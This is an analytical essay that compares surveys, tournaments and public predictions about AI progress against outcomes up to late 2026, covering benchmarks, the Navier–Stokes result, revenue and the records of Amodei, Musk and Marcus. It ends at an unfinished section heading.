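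Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them also require judgement. In 2016, researchers asked how long it would take for full automation to have an even chance of happening gave a median answer of 100 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The combined curve, which also uses answers from the other question format, gives 120 years.

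With effects this large, a difference like that between 2047 and 2055 means little. Changes between surveys are more informative, because AI Impacts kept its questions nearly identical. From 2016 to 2022, though, the date for tasks moved one year earlier while the date for occupations moved 28 years later, so it is hard to say whether researchers had become more optimistic. The 2023 change is much clearer. Both dates moved earlier, and even the format that produced the later answers gave a shorter wait than the combined figure from 2022.

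### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, which could have skewed the results if people excited or worried about AI were more likely to reply. But according to its *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents and sent many reminders. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, too few to change a typical answer much.

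AI Impacts did measure one bias that would make the dates slightly too late. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to reply as researchers in general, and they expected machines to do every task 11 years sooner than other respondents did.

A better reason for doubt is that knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting it. As with the published predictions, the respondents disagreed so widely that many must be wrong by decades. An average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate if the errors cancel, but they won't cancel if most researchers make the same mistake. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the results as rough estimates.

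Survey results can depend more on who is asked than on who replies. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and staff of the AI company Anthropic the same questions. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Anthropic's staff know more about the technology than most people, and some of them work with models before release, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take a job there.

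### Milestones in mathematics and elsewhere

AI Impacts also asked when 39 narrower tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do them within a year if it chose to. In 2023 the respondents gave most of the tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. They expected AI to be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, for example, and to fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents could do both by 2026, so these forecasts were about right or a little late.

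Respondents expected mathematics to take the longest. They thought AI would need 22 years, until about 2045, to prove theorems good enough for today's top mathematics journals. They expected it to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

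AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 2026, about 24 years before the date the researchers gave. The problem asks whether the standard equations for flowing liquids and gases always have well-behaved solutions. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that OpenAI announced the AI-generated solution on September 8. The work reportedly took up to 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing, but the survey set no limit on cost.

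The forecast for publishable theorems failed at the same time, since a solution to Navier–Stokes would be publishable in any top journal. AI systems could also solve some more ordinary research problems. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes a test called First Proof, in which working mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but never posted online. At least one AI system produced an essentially correct solution to seven of them, for tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

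If the chance of success had been the same every year, the respondents' even chance by 2050 would have implied about a 7% chance within three years, by 2026. One such surprise among 39 tasks would be unremarkable, but the two tasks expected to take longest were both achieved almost at once. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) did somewhat better, although they had two more years of evidence. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040.

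The researchers also got the order wrong. They expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house by about 2040, five years before it could prove publishable theorems. In December 2026 no robot can wire a house by itself. When respondents named an occupation that machines would be among the last to take over, their most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), then science (77). Those are among the fields where AI has since advanced fastest. Moravec's paradox had been well known for decades, so it is odd that so many AI researchers still expected work that is hard for people to be the hardest for machines. They may have known the difficulties of their own work better than those of an electrician's work.

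Early results from the 2023 survey are bound to make the researchers look too cautious. Nearly all the dates they forecast are still in the future, so most of the errors that can be seen so far are milestones AI reached sooner than expected. Other forecasts, such as the one for when AI will be able to wire a house, may still prove too early.

The way AI Impacts calculates its dates also makes some of them later. The curves assign no probability to dates before the survey, so every task gets a date after it, even if machines can already do the task. The 2023 list still included transcribing speech and writing simple Python code. Any task that respondents in 2016 had expected before October 2023 was therefore certain to move later, whether or not AI had done it on time. Grace and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 survey had moved later, but this is not necessarily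 a sign of growing pessimism. A separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers, published in a paper also called *Forecasting AI Progress*, found that they expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same group of people, including scientists, company staff, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments). In April and May 2026, the institute asked them about AGI, which the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines in unusual detail.

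To qualify, a system must be on sale and cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, so the standard does not rise as workers start using better tools.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

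The experts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if the panel agrees at some point this century, and they put the chance of that agreement at 80%. Their overall chance for 2050 is therefore about 40%. It reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. This calculation is approximate because it combines median answers to two separate questions.

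The date also depends on when most panellists vote that a system has met the conditions. If a system met every condition in 2040 but the majority took five years to accept it, the forecast event would happen in 2045. Forecasters who expect such a dispute should name a later year than the one in which they expect the technology.

LEAP's definition is in most respects easier to meet than AI Impacts' "every task", since it excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and allows a much higher cost. But the LEAP experts gave a later date, even though they answered two and a half years after the 2023 survey and had seen a great deal of progress in that time. The requirement to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile may explain some of the difference, and so may the vote. The two groups are also very different, so the later date does not mean that AI researchers had changed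 their minds.

The panellists seem to expect more from AI than they used to. In mid-2025 and in spring 2026, they compared AI's likely importance by 2040 with that of past technologies, on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among those who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. In 2026 the experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of it by 2039, so some of them seem to expect that AI will change the world as much as farming did without yet meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

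## Forecasts of AI progress that have come due

Most of the dates that researchers have given for human-level AI are still in the future, so nobody can grade them yet. Narrower forecasts about the next few years are better evidence of which way people err. Since 2021 several organisations have asked forecasters to predict, for example, the best score any AI system will reach on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) by a given day. The organisers write the questions beforehand, so nobody can choose them to suit the results. Forecasters give probabilities or ranges, which show how surprised they should be by the result. When the day comes, the actual score shows whether a forecast was too high or too low. A forecast that was too low is a late error, because AI reached the predicted score sooner than the forecaster expected.

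From 2021 to 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran an early contest to forecast AI scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and that the actual scores fell at the far upper end of what they had thought possible. Steinhardt and the users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did better. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

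### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war, and the institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities participants had given to four AI results, as published in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

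| Result | Chance given by domain experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

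Both groups expected all four results later than they came, but some errors were larger than others. The experts had given the QuALITY score a 43.5% chance, so they had little reason to be surprised by it, while the superforecasters had given the Olympiad gold about one chance in 43. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the same improvements in language models raised all the scores, so the forecasters made one large mistake about language models rather than four separate ones.

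Participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured about 0.01 million.

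The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so they were less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Enthusiasm for their field may explain their better AI forecasts as much as their knowledge of it does.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so someone can have a respectable overall score and still be badly wrong about AI.

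### A survey of people who expected AI soon

People who expect human-level AI soon might make the opposite mistake. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the answers, reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, 17 years earlier than the date in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

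| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixes to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
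| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat too low on OSWorld and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified. Their only large error on a benchmark was for Cybench, which they put 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave and found two likely causes. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would invite scrutiny, so their error was more about what companies would publish than about what AI could do.

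The accurate forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than the jump from 2% to 40.7% suggests. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score to 24%. About two thirds of respondents answered after the announcement, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Those respondents had to foresee a rise of about 17 points rather than 39.

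The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangers. They gave a 60% chance that it would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI counts the 30% forecast as an underestimate, but events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten, and three events are too few to judge anyone's calibration.

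The forecast for annualised revenue, which is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate, was only about half the true figure. AI Digest's starting figure was out of date, and the companies' annualised revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

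But they overestimated public concern, expecting it to rise to more than three times the level it reached. Some thought voters would become alarmed about job losses and AI safety within the year.

### One benchmark, several forecasts

Several other groups forecast the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025. In Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), 15 users had a median forecast of 65.7%, which was 25 percentage points too high, and gave only a 25% chance to a score below 52%. In the summer of 2025, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave a median of 31% and members of the public gave 27%, both of which were too low.

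The LEAP experts had about half a year more evidence than AI Digest's respondents but did worse, perhaps partly because they started from a lower figure. The institute told them that the best score so far was 19%, as measured by Epoch AI, while most of AI Digest's respondents had answered after o3 scored 24%.

By contrast, *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly review, finds that public predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. It acknowledges a selection effect, since people who make notable predictions about the next year or two are more likely to expect impressive AI.

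LEAP's forecasts for FrontierMath were slightly low for 2025 and much too low for later years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the typical expert gave a 25% chance that the score would exceed 41.3% at the end of 2025, so the actual result of about 41% was only a mild surprise. The median forecasts were 55% for the end of 2027 and 75% for the end of 2030. But the best score had already reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by Benjamin Todd, a writer who is also on the panel. The typical expert had given only a 25% chance to a score above 93% in 2030. Todd gives this as one of several cases in which AI passed a forecast years early.

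Experts with low forecasts often thought that the fastest progress was over, that suitable training data was scarce, or that language models could not be creative enough for advanced mathematics. Those with high forecasts pointed to older benchmarks on which scores had climbed steeply within about three years. One of them thought a rise from 19% to 70 or 80% was plausible by 2028. That forecast was high by the panel's standards, but scores rose faster than it predicted.

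### Other questions from LEAP

In November and December 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented that 33% was only five of 15 problems, and that the best earlier models had solved three different ones between them. The advance was therefore smaller than individual models' scores suggest, but AI still reached the experts' 2030 forecast about five years early.

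In April and May 2026 the panel forecast time horizons. A time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The evaluation organisation METR publishes these figures. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, AI had made most of the progress expected by the end of the year, though people who answered before 8 May could not have known that.

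LEAP's experts also misjudged how soon AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem. They gave it a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). OpenAI announced its AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about a year after they answered. Experts with high forecasts had often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems with a team of mathematicians. Those with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years.

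Some of the low forecasts reflected the rules of the prize more than expectations about AI. At least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award, and many respondents thought this made 2027 nearly impossible whatever AI could do. The 10% figure therefore probably understates how likely they thought a solution was. But other forecasters were no closer. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and he notes that the forecast in AI Impacts' 2024 survey was for such a problem to be solved in about 2054, four years later than researchers had said in 2023, even though AI had improved since.

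### Todd's scoring and forecasts beaten early

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts by several groups with about 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His own forecasts were higher than most. He predicted an 80% time horizon of 6 hours at the end of 2026, which seemed on track. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but by his figures the best score had already reached 53% at the end of 2025.

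He probably overstates his error on FrontierMath. He writes that he forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which would be a miss of more than 60 points. But LEAP's questions covered the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so his 32% was most likely for 2025, when the result was about 41%. He forecast 97% for 2030, close to the score AI reached in 2026.

Todd blames his errors mainly on his uncertainty about whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last. In early 2025 he often chose a figure halfway between the faster trend and the slower one before it, but the faster one continued. He also misjudged how steady exponential progress shows up in benchmark scores. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and he reports that his later forecasts were more accurate.

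Many of the errors that Todd and the Forecasting Research Institute describe are in forecasts whose dates have not arrived. As with the early results from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the only errors that can be seen so far are those where something happened sooner than forecast. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high, as he admits, but this can't be confirmed until then.

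The bias does not explain everything, because forecasts whose dates have passed also tended to underestimate progress. The tournament's forecasts did so for its four AI results, as did LEAP's forecast of FrontierMath for the end of 2025. According to Todd, most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by then, and the figure was 5.7%. The errors of AI Digest's respondents were more evenly balanced between too high and too low, and the Metaculus users' forecasts were far too high. Forecasters usually underestimated progress, but those who already expected a great deal from AI often avoided this error.

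Superforecasters may no longer be the most cautious group. In spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years sooner than the median expert did.

### When AI would match the best forecasters

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, recounts a podcast conversation in which the forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. At the time, superforecasters were still ahead of AI systems on ForecastBench, a benchmark the Forecasting Research Institute uses to compare the two.

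*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark by July 2026. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. But a separate contest on Metaculus, in which people and AI systems answered the same questions, gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system.

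Cowen's forecast was about right, and Silver's was roughly a decade too late. LEAP's panellists had answered a harder question, when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. These forecasts can't be settled yet, but the public's already looks too late.

The superforecasters who gave early dates did not necessarily find the achievement impressive. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes some of their reasons. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to numbers helps AI. The institute also tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but these are reasonable objections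 to treating a benchmark result as proof of general skill.

### From test scores to superintelligence

The same objection applies to benchmarks in general. If forecasters have predicted dates that were too late for test scores, their dates for human-level AI and superintelligence may also be too late, but this does not necessarily follow. AI Digest's respondents were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2030. AI Futures Project remarks that this would "naively" put such machines on track for 2030. But respondents who expected them after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about equally well, so the same accuracy would support a later date just as much.

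People who expect the same benchmark scores next year can still disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree partly about how much a benchmark shows about progress towards human-level AI.

Erdil's side has a good argument, which is that benchmarks need clear tasks with checkable results, and ordinary work often has neither. The seven research problems in RE-Bench, for example, are self-contained and give quick feedback, whereas researchers at an AI company may work with millions of lines of code and several unfinished projects at once. Companies also train their models to do well on popular tests. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, said that models become more impressive as fast as people who forecast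 early dates predict, but more useful only as fast as people who forecast late dates predict.

Some of the forecasting results support him. An earlier study of a Metaculus tournament for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The study's author cautioned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. Most forecasters also expected AI to have little visible effect on total output and employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

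Revenue is the best evidence against Patel's view. AI Digest's respondents were among the most optimistic about AI, yet they underestimated its revenue by almost half. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. Todd reports that the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even the *AI 2027* scenario, which has otherwise run ahead of events, underestimated revenue. It gave the leading AI company $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

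A company can train a model to pass a test without making it useful, but customers are less likely to keep paying for something useless. The revenue figures therefore make it unlikely that AI has improved only at benchmarks. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because a business may pay for AI that does one task well, or for a trial that it later abandons. Also, $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, so revenue could grow many times over while people still did most of the work.

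In mathematics, the gap between AI's performance on tests and on real research was small. Todd had expected AI to have much more trouble coming up with new ideas than solving problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath. But OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes solution in the same month that he put the best FrontierMath score at 94%, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. People who expected progress on the benchmark to come later than it did made the same error about research. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though, because a proof can be checked without building anything or waiting for an experiment.

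Forecasters who do well over the short range still disagree about the long range. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and how much danger they saw from AI or anything else by 2100. A more direct test will come in 2030, when the institute grades a question on whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

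## Public predictions by company leaders and critics

Few people follow forecasting tournaments. Most predictions that reach the public come from the heads of AI companies and well-known critics, who choose their own subjects, seldom give probabilities and often leave key terms undefined. Grading these predictions fairly requires checking each person's original words, which often differ from what people remember.

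### Radiologists, code and the smartest human

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who worked for Google, said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten, which would move the deadline to late 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the prediction as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

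That is good evidence against Hinton's advice but a poor test of his forecast, which was about skill, not the number of jobs. If machines read scans better and more cheaply, hospitals might order more scans and need more radiologists to deal with the results. The five-year date was still too early. By 2021 neural networks could match radiologists at finding certain diseases on certain kinds of scan, but none could do the whole job.

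In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all the code that anyone produces. On that reading he was badly wrong, since Fortune (2026) put AI's share at about 20 to 40% in most businesses in January 2026. The same article called the prediction largely true of Anthropic, but it gave his deadline as six to nine months rather than three to six.

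Even at Anthropic, whether Amodei's prediction came true depends on which code one counts. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reports Amodei's figure. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that as of May 2026, Claude had written "more than 80%" of the code that staff merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. This measure excludes the single-use scripts for which people rely on AI most. By this stricter measure, Anthropic may still have been short of 90% eight months after Amodei's deadline.

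The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much it helps. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* guesses that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code are less than twice as productive, because AI lets them easily produce a lot of code that is worth very little. METR (2026) suggests that AI's code may also be wordier than a person's, and notes that Anthropic put the overall speed-up of its research and development at "well short of" twofold.

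Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, guessed in April 2024 that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". The next day, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of today's AI, quoted this in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* and offered to bet against it. By the end of 2025, no AI was generally smarter than every person, though some systems already beat most people at particular kinds of work.

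In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, might come that year and otherwise "next year for sure", according to *2025 in AI predictions*. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, it has not come. On 31 August 2026 he predicted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complains that Musk just pushed the date back two years. The two claims are not quite the same, since only the later one excludes physical work, but the complaint is mostly fair. Musk made them 29 months apart, and the second date was 24 months later than the first. In 2022 he had expected AGI by 2029, which is later than any of these dates and could still turn out to be right.

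### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for AI policy, and wrote in a blog post about them that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work on their own for hours, days or weeks. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tries to make this prediction testable.

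Greenblatt infers that powerful AI would be able to do three things:

- carry out AI research with almost no human help, at least as fast as people now do it;
- do nearly all the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory, in most fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt would count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He treated Anthropic's statement as a forecast of about 50% and gave his own as 6%. Under the squared-error score, Anthropic's penalty would be 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives in time. Greenblatt's would be less than 0.004 if it doesn't and 0.88 if it does.

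Greenblatt also didn't want to wait until 2027 to find out whether Anthropic's forecast was right. Anthropic had published no intermediate predictions apart from Amodei's remark about code, so in late 2025 Greenblatt wrote some on its behalf. He compressed the timeline of the *AI 2027* scenario to about 60% of its length, so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027.

| Month | Speed-up of the company's research engineers | Engineering work AI can usually do |
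|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Much more | Virtually all research engineering |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look like this timeline's March 2026. That is closer to what happened, since AI can often do a day's engineering work but not usually a project of several months. The speed-ups are harder to check because Anthropic's "well short of" twofold describes all its research and development, which can speed up much less than its engineers do. Greenblatt was too cautious about revenue, however. He expected AI companies to reach about $100 billion annualised by May 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that in July 2026.

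The prediction is therefore still open but well behind schedule. AI has come closest to it in mathematics, but Anthropic's forecast covers most disciplines.

### The critics' predictions

Marcus replied to Musk's date of 2029 in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (2022). He predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to follow a film, reliably answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, or translate any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win if one system could do three of the five.

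In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a harder version of the bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They dropped the kitchen task and added six others, including writing Pulitzer-standard books and Oscar-standard screenplays and making Nobel-standard discoveries.

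In September 2026 Marcus said AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. This seems too harsh. Chatbots in 2026 routinely read novels and answer questions about them, and *2025 in AI predictions* said at the end of 2025 that AI could perhaps pass that test. AI could probably do the film and proof tasks too. The coding task is harder to judge. In January 2026 the software developer Willison (2026) described how one engineer and one AI agent wrote the core of a web browser in three days. It was 20,000 lines long, twice the length Marcus had asked for, but it failed to show one of the images on a test page, and an expert had directed the work.

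A generous judge might count four of the ten tasks as done, while a strict judge might count none, because the tasks contain words such as "reliably", "arbitrary" and "bug-free". For the proofs, the suggested test is twenty papers from different areas of mathematics, and AI must get all twenty right. On the generous count, Marcus would still be ahead of Brundage but would be losing the 2022 bet, because the same four tasks are on that bet's list of five. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows a similar early forecast, with an 83% chance that Marcus would beat Brundage and a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of his earlier tasks before 2030.

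In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Gary Marcus said with high confidence that there would be no AGI that year, that chatbots would still make things up, and that AI would replace few if any radiologists. These predictions were right but fairly safe, since about half of his predictions were that something would continue. He also made a riskier prediction, with medium confidence, that the big AI companies' valuations might start to fall, but OpenAI's roughly tripled between late 2024 and late 2025. He had already admitted to being "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024.

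Marcus's worst forecast was about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said AI would probably produce "world-class mathematicians" within a year, which Marcus called "pure fantasy", according to Todd. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fourteen months after Schmidt spoke. Schmidt's forecast was perhaps two months too early, so it was much closer than those of Marcus or most AI researchers.

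The writer Ed Zitron, another popular critic, has argued that technology companies turned to AI because they had run out of ways to grow. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company". In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu compares this claim with Meta's accounts, which show that revenue grew 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and 30% in the first half of 2026. A company whose sales grow that fast is not dying in any normal sense, although Zitron gave no date and can always answer that it hasn't happened yet. He also thought Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow, and both grew by more than 10% in 2025.

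### Lists of failures

Hinton, Musk and Amodei all appear in collections of bad predictions, but these collections can't show how often people like them are wrong. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), for example, sorts predictions into "closed", meaning false, and "open", and has no category for those that came true. If company leaders made a thousand predictions and 200 failed, an archive that collected twenty of the failures would show twenty misses out of twenty. It would show the same if 800 had failed. Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of predictions, including those that nobody remembers because they turned out right. The archive also includes the disputed *Life* quotation from Minsky among the failures without any warning.

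AI Forecast Ledger is better because it also records successes. One of its five settled forecasts, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came true. But this 20% success rate covers only five famous predictions. The ledger chooses the "loudest" predictions, and bold predictions are more likely both to attract attention and to fail.

Todd judges company leaders much less harshly, finding them only slightly too optimistic over 18 months. He reckons that someone who assumed that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That multiplies the leaders' predicted waits by one to three, close to Novella's advice to double or triple them.

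Schmidt's prediction fits, since he said twelve months and it took about fourteen. Amodei's fits only if he meant Anthropic's own code rather than everyone's. It is too soon to say whether Musk's 2024 prediction fits. He allowed about 21 months and 32 have passed, so the multiplier is already above 1.5 and will keep rising until the AI he predicted exists.

Todd's upper figure may be too low because an 18-month period is too short to observe that something took three years. The predictions with the longest delays, including the most ambitious ones, are still open. His rule is reasonable for a new product or a test score expected within months, but there is much less reason to apply it to a date for superintelligence. Amodei's review of his own record is similar to Todd's. In a 2026 interview with Patel, he said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two",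 which is a large margin for a prediction made two years ahead.

### Whether incentives move the dates

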